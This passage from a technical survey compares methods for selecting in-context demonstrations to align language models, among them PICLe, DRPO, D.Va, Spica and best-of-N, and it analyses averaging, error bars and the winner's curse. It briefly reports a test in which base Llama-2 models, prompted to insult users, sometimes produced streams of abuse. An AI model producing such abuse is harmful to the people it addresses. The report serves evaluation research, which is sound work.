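| Most similar to the test statement | 84.6 | 71.5 | 55.9 | 92.4 |
| Most probable under the original model | 71.8 | 68.0 | 50.8 | 87.0 |
| PICLe | 88.1 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 93.1 |

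PICLe is clearly ahead in the first three columns of results, and it uses one fixed set of demonstrations per persona, while the similarity method picks new ones for every test statement. Both halves of the score matter, since ranking by the persona copy's probability alone gave 72.1% on Llama-2, hardly better than the original model's 71.8%. PICLe also led on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, where it scored 76.0% and was the only method to beat random choice (71.0%).

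The advantage looks much smaller in the last column. In the main experiment, the pool mixed statements that fit the persona with statements that contradict it, and Choi and Li fine-tuned the copy on all of them without the yes-or-no labels. The copy therefore learned to produce both kinds of statement, so its probabilities are a poor estimate of $p(x \mid \phi)$. When they restricted both fine-tuning and selection to fitting statements, which matches the derivation more closely, random choice rose to 91.5% and PICLe to 93.1%. PICLe's lead over similarity shrank to 0.7 points (p-value about 0.10).

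So most of the benefit came from showing the model statements that fit the persona, which anyone with the labels can do without a score. This may also explain much of PICLe's lead in the main experiment. Choi and Li print the selected statements for six personas. Of PICLe's 18 choices, 16 fit the persona, compared with 4 of 18 for the most-probable method and about 9 expected from random choice. It isn't obvious why fitting statements score higher when the copy was trained on fitting and non-fitting statements equally often.

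The restricted experiment rules out the explanation that the model merely copied the answer from its demonstrations. All three demonstrations have the answer "yes", but the correct answer is "no" for half the test statements, so a model that only copied would have scored 50%.

Agreement with statements is a narrow test of alignment. A model can answer yes to "I care about other people's feelings" and then write a cold reply to someone who is grieving. The 300 held-out test statements also come from the same dataset as the demonstrations and share their format, so they measure generalisation only to new sentences of a familiar kind. Choi and Li list free-form text as future work. An ordinary demonstration has a question and a long answer, so that work would require deciding whether $\delta$ should score the question, the answer or both, a choice that did not arise in their experiment. The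 study tested only three model families, all from 2023 or earlier.

### DRPO

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, score the demonstration's answer for quality. Their method, DRPO, needs no probabilities. It starts with 16 questions and draft answers, three from URIAL and 13 written by GPT-4. Half the questions are harmful requests and half ask for information. DRPO then improves each answer separately:

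1. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the question and picks two to five criteria that matter for it. It can choose from a list of 14, which includes clarity, empathy, conciseness and admitting the limits of its knowledge, or propose its own.
2. The judge grades the demonstration's current answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion and writes a short reason for each grade.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the answer in the light of those comments, and the new version goes back to step 2.

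If $R_q$ is the set of criteria for question $q$, the score of an answer $\sigma$ is the average grade:

$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma \mid R_q) = \frac{1}{|R_q|} \sum_{r \in R_q} r(\sigma).$$

Suppose a demonstration answers a question about last week's election. The judge might choose to rate it on factuality, clarity and limitations, and give it 4, 5 and 2, for an average score of 3.67. In its comments, the judge would tell the rewriter to say that the model has no access to recent news. With a fixed list of criteria, the judge might have rated depth and engagement instead.

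Singla and colleagues describe the rewriting as a beam search, but the settings in their appendix are a width of one (a single version kept at each step), one rewrite per step and a depth of five. With those settings, the search is five rewrites in a row, and the algorithm returns the last. There is never a second version to compare, so the numerical score can influence the result only as part of the feedback to the rewriter.

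This procedure doesn't involve the model that will eventually use the demonstrations, so it needs only 11 calls per demonstration, or 176 for all 16. One round of value impact for the same demonstrations, with 50 queries, would take 800 answers from the model and at least 800 judge calls.

DRPO's second stage optimises a system prompt for each model. The judge grades the answers that the model produces when given that prompt and two of the finished demonstrations. DRPO therefore scores system prompts by their effect on the model's answers, though on only one query per step, and scores demonstrations by their own quality.

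#### Results and ablations

When a user asks a question, DRPO retrieves the two most similar demonstrations from the pool of 16, which is the same for every model. DRPO beat URIAL on all seven models for which the study reports DRPO scores. The eighth model, GPT-4, appears only with a basic prompt for comparison. The table gives averages on just-eval-instruct without the safety questions. A newer and stricter version of GPT-4 graded the answers, so the URIAL scores are lower than those Lin and colleagues reported.

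| Model | Basic prompt | URIAL | Full DRPO | DRPO demonstrations only | DRPO system prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 4.04 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 | 4.04 | 3.67 |
| Llama-2-70B (base) | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.17 | 3.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.42 | 4.34 |

Removing the demonstrations lowered the score by 0.21 to 0.60, while removing the optimised system prompt lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.13. The choice of criteria also seems to matter. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average fell from 4.06 to 3.86 when the judge used six fixed criteria for the demonstrations. It fell even though the fixed list had an advantage, since the benchmark grades those same six aspects. This result comes from one model, though, and the paper gives no error bars. Search methods differed by only 0.04, but that comparison is weak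 evidence about the demonstrations because their search already had a width of one.

Singla and colleagues don't report an experiment with the 16 draft answers, which would have shown what the grading and rewriting added. GPT-4 wrote 13 of the drafts, and they may have been nearly as good as the final versions. The researchers also don't check whether demonstrations with higher grades lead to better answers, which is the assumption that justifies grading them.

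DRPO's gains over URIAL are largest in depth. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, DRPO scored 4.07 for depth against URIAL's 3.44, but only 4.53 against 4.41 for factuality. Since versions of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the demonstrations, graded them and then graded the benchmark, some of the improvement may come from matching the kind of answers GPT-4 Turbo rates highly. One of the comparisons is also doubtful, because the URIAL results for Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base Llama-3-8B are identical on all five aspects, which suggests a copying error.

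The shared pool is modest evidence that demonstrations can help models they were not designed for. The paper's "prompt transfer" experiment isn't evidence of this, because it swaps only the optimised system prompts of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, not the demonstrations. The scores barely change (4.06 to 4.03 for Mistral, 4.23 to 4.19 for Llama), as one would expect if the system prompt contributes little.

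### Scores built from the model's probabilities

Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to questions or known answers. They were designed for and tested on tasks with right answers.

TopK + ConE comes from Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*. For each test question, it retrieves the 30 most similar candidates and then ranks groups of demonstrations by how predictable they make the question. If $x$ is the question and $c$ the demonstrations, the best group minimises

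$$H(x \mid c) = H(x, c) - H(c),$$

where $H(x, c)$ is the model's surprise (the negative log-probability) at reading the demonstrations followed by the question, and $H(c)$ is its surprise at the demonstrations alone. The idea is that a model answers better when it "understands" the question better. On seven classification datasets with Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was 77.9%, against 76.1% for similarity alone and 71.2% for random choice. Peng and colleagues also found gains in translation and with tuned chat models, but used no model above 13 billion parameters. The method is still in circulation, and *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) sets out the same procedure.

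The evidence for the idea itself is weaker. Scrambling short runs of words in the test inputs lowered accuracy on movie-review sentiment from 81.9% to 52.7% with one demonstration. But scrambling can also destroy the information needed to classify a review, so the drop doesn't show the effect of understanding alone.

A more basic problem for alignment is that ConE's score depends on the next question and not on the next answer. If two demonstrations share a question but one has a polite answer and the other a rude one, they will probably make a new question about equally predictable, so ConE would give them similar scores.

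D.Va, short for Demonstration Validation, does take answers into account. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *D.Va*, start from the difficulty that nobody knows the right answer to the test question $x_t$ in advance. They use the most similar example in the pool as a substitute, because its question $x_v$ comes with a known answer $y_v$. A candidate $d$ then gets the score

$$(1-\lambda)\big[-\log p(y_v \mid d, x_v)\big] + \lambda \left[-\log \frac{p(x_t \mid d)}{p(x_v \mid d)}\right],$$

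and lower is better. The first part measures how surprising the known answer is after the demonstration. The second corrects for the difference between the two questions: if the demonstration makes the test question harder to predict than the substitute, the score gets worse. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.6.

D.Va therefore tests a demonstration on a single neighbouring question, using a probability instead of a generated answer. Across eight classification datasets, it reached 69.3% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, compared with 66.1% for ConE and 64.9% for similarity. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the figures were 75.4%, 72.6% and 72.3%. The study also covered translation, summarisation and question answering, but not preferences. Using D.Va for alignment would require treating the pool's existing answers as the right ones. It would then favour demonstrations that make those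 answers likely and ignore different answers that people like just as much.

GenICL, from *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model* (2025), learns which demonstrations help. Zhang, Lan and colleagues put one candidate at a time before a training question and record the probability of the correct answer. They label the candidates with the highest probabilities as preferred and those with the lowest as not preferred. They then train a small set of extra weights on these labels and use the result to rank candidates for new questions. Developers normally use this training algorithm with human feedback, but here the labels are based only on the probability of the correct answer.

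GenICL, tested mostly with the original Llama-7B, had the best score on 16 of 19 datasets. Some gains were large, such as 84.6% against 80.0% for the next best method on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Others were within a point. During training, GenICL scores each demonstration separately, but the best individual demonstrations may not form the best set, a limitation noted in the paper.

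### What the scores need

The methods differ in how much access they require to a model:

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICLe | How much fine-tuning on the pool raises a statement's probability | Weights | Yes-or-no agreement with persona statements |
| GenICL | Learned estimate of whether a demonstration makes the right answer likelier | Weights | Task performance |
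| TopK + ConE | How predictable the test question becomes | Probabilities | Task performance |
| D.Va | How probable a neighbouring question's known answer becomes | Probabilities | Task performance |
| DRPO | A judge's grades for the demonstration's own answer | Text only | Judged answers to open-ended questions |

Value impact also needs only text, but much more of it. A customer who can see only a closed model's answers is therefore limited to DRPO's approach or full trials, unless another model can do the scoring, which sometimes works. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama chose demonstrations using D.Va and the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered the questions, accuracy was 75.2%, almost the same as when the larger model chose its own. Those two models are closely related, though, and Peng and colleagues found that even Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B could disagree about which of two random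 selections was better.

DRPO is the only method in the table tested on open-ended answers, and it takes the least account of how the model responds to a demonstration. The methods that use probabilities have better evidence that their scores are useful, but that evidence comes from tasks such as classification.

### When a good-looking demonstration has a poor effect

A demonstration can fit the target perfectly and still give the model no new information. In PICLe's restricted experiment, every candidate fitted the persona, yet the most probable statements gave 87.0%, compared with 91.5% for random ones. For an interest in literature, the most probable choices included "Books are an important part of my life", which fits the persona but adds very little information about it.

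Better writing can also weaken a demonstration. In RIDE, rewriting the refusals as longer answers removed most of their effect on safety. A judge grading those answers for depth or helpfulness could easily have preferred the longer versions, and the loss appeared only when the demonstrations were tried on other questions.

A good demonstration is sometimes wrong for the question at hand. In the GenICL study, most candidate demonstrations didn't help the model answer most test questions correctly, even though they were correct examples from ordinary datasets. A judge who sees only the demonstration can't detect this, because whether it helps depends on the question that follows.

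The rest of the set matters too. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, studied demonstrations that tell a model what a group of people thinks, such as the majority answers to survey questions in one country. They scored the whole set by its coherence, which is how well a base model can predict each answer from all the others, and searched for the answers that maximize this score. The search needs the model's probabilities but no human labels. They then randomly altered the answers to build a less coherent set with the same questions and the same proportion of correct answers.

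With Llama-3.1-70B, the less coherent demonstrations did about eight points worse on two opinion surveys. On one of them, GlobalOpinionQA, they were no better than using none. Checking the answers one at a time would have shown both sets to be equally accurate. The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, on preferences between pairs of responses and open-ended political answers, so coherence may matter less for the kind of demonstration that RIDE and DRPO use.

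## What does averaging over inputs do to the choice?

Value impact, like most scores based on trial answers, is an average over the scoring set. Averaging works well when a demonstration has roughly the same effect on every question. When the effects differ, the demonstration with the best average may still make a large share of the answers worse.

Suppose demonstration A raises the grade by 2 points on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the other half, while demonstration B raises it by 0.4 points on every input. A might show a long answer in numbered steps, which suits requests for instructions but spoils replies to people who want sympathy.

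| Choice | Instructions | Sympathy | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for every input | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| B for every input | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| The better one for each input | +2 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 |

Ranking by the mean picks A, even though half the users would get better answers with no demonstration. A worst-case rule, which compares candidates by their lowest score, picks B. Choosing separately for each input gives 1.2, more than twice the score of either demonstration alone.

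A's lead also depends on the mix of inputs. If A helps on a share $p$ of them, its mean is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which equals B's 0.4 at $p = 7/15$, or about 46.7%. In a scoring set of 50, A wins only if it helps on at least 24 inputs. Even if A helps on exactly half of users' questions, about one in three random samples of 50 would favour B.

Some rules fall between the mean and the worst case. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses a validation set to compute a high-probability bound on each prompt's loss, and keeps only the prompts whose bound is acceptable. The loss can be a mean, or a measure such as conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst cases. In the example, the average over the worst share $t$ of inputs is 0.4 for B whatever $t$ is. For A it is −1 up to $t = 0.5$ and $2 - 1.5/t$ after that. A scores higher only when $t$ is above about 94%, so ignoring the best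 7% of inputs reverses the choice.

A strict worst-case rule can reject a good candidate because of one unusually bad answer or grading mistake. Averaging over the worst fifth is less sensitive to any one grade, but with a scoring set of 50, it still relies on only ten grades.

### Inputs, repeated answers, criteria and people

A published alignment score often combines several averages. Averaging over inputs makes the score depend less on which questions happened to be in the scoring set. It also hides the kinds of question on which a demonstration does harm, but reporting a separate mean for each kind reveals them.

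Scores can also be averaged over repeated answers to the same prompt. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a good reply and then a bad one. Averaging the grades of several answers removes much of this noise, but it hides how often the bad replies occur. Han asked base Llama-2 models, with demonstrations in the prompt, to insult the user and swear. Four responses from each model included at least one polite refusal and at least one stream of abuse. If a judge gave each refusal 5 and each abusive reply 1, equal numbers of the two would average 3, the same as a mediocre reply every time. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) recommends tail measures because most generated text is normal, so rare harmful outputs may barely change the mean.

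Averaging over criteria gives a single number to rank by and cancels some of the error in individual grades, but it also hides trade-offs, such as the one in RIDE between safety and the other criteria. Weighting the criteria equally is a judgement about what matters, even if nobody made it deliberately. DRPO's per-question criteria don't avoid this, because the judge still averages the grades. *PICACO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes how values such as stimulation and tradition can conflict, and how models struggle to reconcile several values in one prompt. A prompt may therefore get a high average by serving one value and neglecting another.

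Finally, an average over people removes individual raters' quirks but also hides disagreements between groups. If 60% of users like a formal tone and rate it 1 point higher, while 40% dislike it and rate it 1 point lower, the mean effect is +0.2 points. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues) makes this objection to tuning with a single reward score, which can reflect users' preferences only on average. A judge model that returns one grade has the same limitation.

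### How many inputs, and why the same ones

The standard error measures how far an average would typically move if the researcher drew a fresh set of inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for $n$ independent questions with scores $s_i$ and mean $\bar{s}$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

Halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs. In the example, A's effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, so with 50 inputs the standard error of its mean is about 0.21. A leads B by only 0.1, and a 95% confidence interval around a lead of that size would need about 865 inputs to exclude zero.

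The formula assumes the questions are independent, but ten rewordings of one question are closer to one input than to ten. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

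Candidates should also face the same inputs. Some questions are easy and get high grades after almost any demonstration, so a candidate tested on its own set of questions could win just by drawing easier ones. When two candidates answer the same questions, the researcher can subtract their grades question by question, and the shared difficulty cancels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two candidates' grades, the standard error of the difference is

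$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\, \text{SE}_A \text{SE}_B}.$$

With 50 questions and grades that have a standard deviation of 1 for both candidates, the standard error of the difference between their average grades is 0.20 with no correlation, 0.14 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.09 with a correlation of 0.8. This improvement requires no extra questions, but it doesn't help with A and B, because B's effect is constant and there is no shared variation to remove.

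Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of questions separately from the noise in the answers, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, the noise in the answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analysis did not compare them question by question. Comparing them this way lowered the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects even larger reductions in controlled experiments on similar models. Comparing two demonstrations on one model resembles such an experiment, unless the demonstrations have opposite effects on different kinds of question.

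That doesn't mean that repeated answers are the best use of a budget. Let $V$ be the variance between questions, $\sigma^2$ the average variance between answers to the same question, and $K$ the number of answers to each. The variance of the mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third. Using those extra answers on new questions instead would cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds here, because the variance between questions remains. So repeating answers makes most sense when suitable questions are scarce.

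Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower setting. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would have reduced into differences between questions that averaging can't reduce. A demonstration chosen at temperature zero may also be the wrong one for users who receive more varied answers.

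### A fixed set or a new choice for each input

With perfect knowledge of every score, per-input selection can't do worse than a fixed set. If $v(q, c)$ is the grade that demonstration $c$ produces on question $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_c v(q, c)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_c \mathbb{E}_q\big[v(q, c)\big].$$

In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.5. But nobody knows the scores for a new question in advance, so practical methods choose by a substitute, most often similarity.

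Han's retrieval study is an early test of this. The retriever, Contriever, converted each question into a list of numbers and picked the pool questions closest to the test question. Han skipped examples longer than 500 tokens and added the rest until they filled about 3,000 tokens, placing the most similar one last, next to the test question. The study used 300 test prompts from outside the pool and five answers to each. The demonstrations didn't have to match closely. For a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, the retriever found one question about elements and several requests for poems on other subjects, and the model sometimes combined the two kinds of example well.

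Retrieval's lead of 15.5 points over random demonstrations is much larger than the uncertainty of about 2 points on each win rate, so choosing by similarity is better than choosing at random. The study gives less evidence about whether per-input selection beats a good fixed set, because Han didn't test one. URIAL's fixed prompt did beat retrieval on Llama-2-7b. Both studies are from 2023 and used models now far behind the best, so the size of either gap today is uncertain.

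A researcher could avoid relying on similarity by trying every candidate on the user's own question and grading the results. But by then the model has already written several answers, so it would be simplest to return the highest-graded one. This is close to best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one.

Best-of-$N$ can only pick from the answers the model writes. If each answer has a 1% chance of being good, the chance of at least one good answer among 16 is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. If demonstrations raise each answer's chance from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one good answer rises to 81%. Without the demonstrations, reaching 81% would take about 168 answers.

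Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, combine the two approaches:

1. Retrieve examples that are relevant to the question and whose answers have high rewards.
2. Have the model rewrite those answers in the format and style of the task.
3. Put the rewritten examples in the prompt and generate $N$ new answers.
4. Return the answer that the reward model scores highest.

On safety and mathematics benchmarks with several models, they report better results for the same $N$, and need a smaller $N$ to match earlier results. They also give a mathematical argument that the examples shift the model towards high-reward answers. The reward model is used to choose both the examples and the answer, so if it overrates long answers, both steps will favour length. Comparing the method with a fixed set of equally good examples, followed by the same best-of-$N$ step, would show what retrieval adds.

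Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, use the model's own attempts instead of a pool. Their procedure generates answers one after another and puts only those with high rewards back into the prompt. They prove that ordinary best-of-$N$ is suboptimal in a simplified mathematical model of how answers arise.

### Spica: choosing examples by a group's values

Similarity doesn't account for what the reader values. Two groups may both want answers to be correct and respectful but disagree about which matters more, and the most similar example may not show that difference. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds two measures of how a group rated each example. Each example in its pool, called a scenario, contains a prompt, five responses that follow different strategies, and people's ratings from 1 to 5 of how appropriate each response is.

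Stability measures agreement within the group. It is minus the variance between people's ratings of the same response, averaged over the responses, so zero is the best possible value. Contrast measures how strongly people distinguish between responses. It is the variance between one person's ratings of the different responses, averaged over people. Here are three invented scenarios with two raters and, for brevity, only three responses:

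| Scenario | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, shared preferences | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Strong, opposed preferences | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 5 | −2.67 | 2.67 |
| Indifference | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first scenario shows the model what the group wants. Averaging each response's ratings would give 3, 3, 3 in both of the other scenarios, even though the people in them feel very differently.

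Spica then takes a weighted sum of the two measures and similarity. For each group, it fits the weights by linear regression to predict how far the group's ratings on a retrieved scenario will differ from its ratings on the new question.

Chen and colleagues recruited 544 people in the United States to rate the scenarios and divided them into four groups by party (Republican or Democrat) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. The prompts came from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and mostly concerned values or controversial subjects. The researchers used 360 prompts for retrieval and 150 for tuning, and held out 75 for the final test, in which another 120 people rated the answers. The table shows how much better or worse each group rated GPT-4o's answers with examples than its answers without them, in points on the 5-point scale.

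| Group | Retrieval by similarity | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, religious | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Democrat, not religious | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Republican, religious | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Republican, not religious | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Mean of the four | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Retrieval by similarity had a positive effect for both Democratic groups and a negative effect for both Republican ones, but on average it looks almost useless. Spica's effect was positive for all four groups, though both Democratic groups rated its answers slightly lower than those from retrieval by similarity.

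These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weak. No method was significantly better across all the groups combined. The gain of 0.16 over similarity had a p-value of 0.044 for non-religious Republicans and 0.051 for religious ones, and a standard correction for testing four groups would require a value below 0.0125. With Llama 3-8B, the best version of Spica was only 0.005 points ahead. Only two people from each group rated each scenario, so the stability scores must have been very noisy.

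The prompt format also differed between the two methods. When demonstrations were chosen by similarity, the prompt showed only the top-rated response to each retrieved question, while this version of Spica showed the best and the worst. Some of the gain may have come from including the worst responses. Chen and colleagues tested no model newer than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

When the researchers merged the four groups into one, Spica did slightly worse than choosing demonstrations by similarity. They suggest that a mixed group has few consistent norms. If so, a group's ratings are useful only when its members have norms in common.

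### When per-input selection loses

Per-input selection has to be accurate enough to beat the best fixed choice. Suppose a selector picks the better of A and B with probability $r$, whatever the input. With the original half-and-half mix, its mean is $1.5r - 0.3$, which beats A's 0.5 only if the selector is right more than 53% of the time. The required accuracy is higher when one demonstration is good for nearly every input, because choosing per input then mostly adds chances to choose badly. If A helps on 90% of inputs, using A everywhere gives 1.7 and a perfect selector gives 1.84, so an imperfect selector has to be right more than 91% of the time to beat A.

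Poor retrieval can lead to bad choices of demonstrations. When the user asked to be insulted, Han's retriever found two questions answered with refusals and three harmless questions answered normally. Han suspects this mixture is why the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. In Spica, the regression for the non-religious groups sometimes learned that the most similar scenarios were less useful than more distant ones.

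Scores on single inputs are also noisy. Suppose each graded answer has a random error with standard deviation 1, and demonstration C is truly 0.4 points better than D on a particular question. Comparing one answer from each picks C only about 61% of the time. If C has the same advantage on 50 questions, comparing the averages picks it about 98% of the time. A fixed set can't adapt to each question, but it can be chosen using this much more reliable comparison.

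Sampling more answers doesn't correct for a flawed reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) tested best-of-$N$ with up to 1,024 answers on mathematics and general knowledge, and found that accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell. A larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. *Majority of the Bests* reports that best-of-$N$ with an imperfect reward model often misses the correct answer, even though that answer is often its most frequent result over repeated trials. Repeating the selection and taking the most common result can therefore help when answers are short and definite. Open-ended replies rarely repeat word for word, so this method can't be applied directly to alignment.

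*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that the selection and order of examples made a significant difference on reasoning tasks, even in prompts with dozens to hundreds of examples. Longer context windows could still make the choice less pressing, since one fixed prompt can now hold demonstrations for many kinds of input.

The remaining drawback is the computation required. The trials for a fixed set of demonstrations run once, before use, and a server can store its processing of the fixed prompt and reuse it. Retrieval by similarity requires no extra answers, but the demonstrations change with every question, so the model has to process them each time. Best-of-16 on 10,000 questions requires generating and scoring 160,000 answers. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) reduces this computation by sampling in two stages. The first estimates how widely the rewards vary for each prompt, and the second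 allocates the remaining samples to the prompts where they are likely to help.

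## How much of a winning score is luck?

Averaging over a scoring set makes every candidate's score more accurate, but picking the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 100 demonstrations are all equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because each one happens to do better or worse on the particular questions in the scoring set. The top scorer will look like the best, but its lead will disappear on new questions. This upward bias in the winning score is called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and then tend to be disappointed by it.

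### The size of the overstatement

Candidates usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. Write $\theta_k$ for the true effect of candidate $k$, averaged over all the questions users might ask, and $m_k$ for its measured score:

$$m_k = \theta_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

The true effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the true spread. The measurement errors $\varepsilon_k$ have mean zero and standard deviation $e$, which is the per-input standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs. The overstatement follows in three steps:

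1. The measured scores have variance $\sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2$. The highest of $K$ scores is on average $\sigma\kappa$ above the mean, where $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.
2. Only a share $h^2 = s^2/\sigma^2$ of that variance is real. The best estimate of a candidate's true effect, given its score, is $\mu + h^2(m_k - \mu)$. The winner's true lead over the average candidate is therefore $h^2\sigma\kappa$ on average.
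3. Subtracting the true lead from the measured lead gives the expected overstatement, $(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\kappa$.

The derivation assumes that the true effects and the errors are normally distributed, and that the errors have the same variance for every candidate and are independent of each other and of the true effects. It also assumes that the researcher fixed the list of candidates before seeing any scores.

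In an invented example, a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, the per-input standard deviation is 1.2, and the true spread is 0.10.

| Candidates | Inputs | $e$ | $h^2$ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

With 50 inputs, the size of RIDE's scoring set, the winner looks 0.49 points better than the average candidate but is really 0.13 better, so about three quarters of its apparent lead is luck. The last two rows both use 50,000 answers. Adding inputs raises the true lead to 0.22, while adding candidates raises it only to 0.16 and makes the overstatement worse.

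Someone who knew every candidate's true effect could pick one 0.25 points better than average ($s\kappa$). The candidate with the highest measured score achieves a fraction $h$ of that gain, about half with 50 inputs and 88% with 500.

In practice the candidates share some error, because they are scored on the same questions. Shared error can't change the ranking, so $e$ should include only the error that differs between candidates.

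Searches that reuse the scoring set, such as RIDE's combination search and the greedy search that Zhao and colleagues ran on MT-Bench, are a more serious problem. Keeping the changes that raise the score is itself a form of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a change that truly lowers the score by one standard error. It will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain averages half a standard error.

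### What happens with small scoring sets

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) gave early evidence that a few labelled examples are an unreliable guide to the best prompt. For each type of fact, such as people's birthplaces, they had about 12 wordings of the prompt and only five labelled examples to choose between them. They hid one example, put the other four in the prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to the hidden answer, and repeated this for each example. The wordings they chose this way closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. For most of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested, the chosen wording beat an average one only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the results.

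If the formula applies, closing 20 to 40% of the gap means $h$ was 0.2 to 0.4 and only 4 to 16% of the variance in the measured scores was real. The true values may be a little higher. Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its held-out accuracy and reported that same accuracy, so the winner's curse inflates their figure for the best wording too, which makes the gap look larger than it was.

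In a more detailed test, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang set aside 600 other items to measure how well each instruction really worked. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

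| Model size and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The loops that used 16 scoring items finished with scores 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points for those that used 256. On Banking77, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

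Hu and Tang also tested the formula on single selections, using nine combinations of model, task and software and sets of 8 to 256 items. The share of the winner's lead that remained on other items differed from $h^2$ by 0.064 on average. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained. The formula fits less well once a loop has reused its items for several rounds. The measured gains from later changes were inflated by less than the formula implies, possibly because a new instruction has to beat the current one's score, which luck has already raised.

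They also tested MIPROv2, an optimiser that can choose both demonstrations and instructions, but they ran it on instructions only. The results are therefore evidence about its selection step, not about demonstrations. MIPROv2 proposed 16 instructions and searched among them in 24 trials, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks.

| Task | Scoring items | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement | Overstatement from the formula |
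|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

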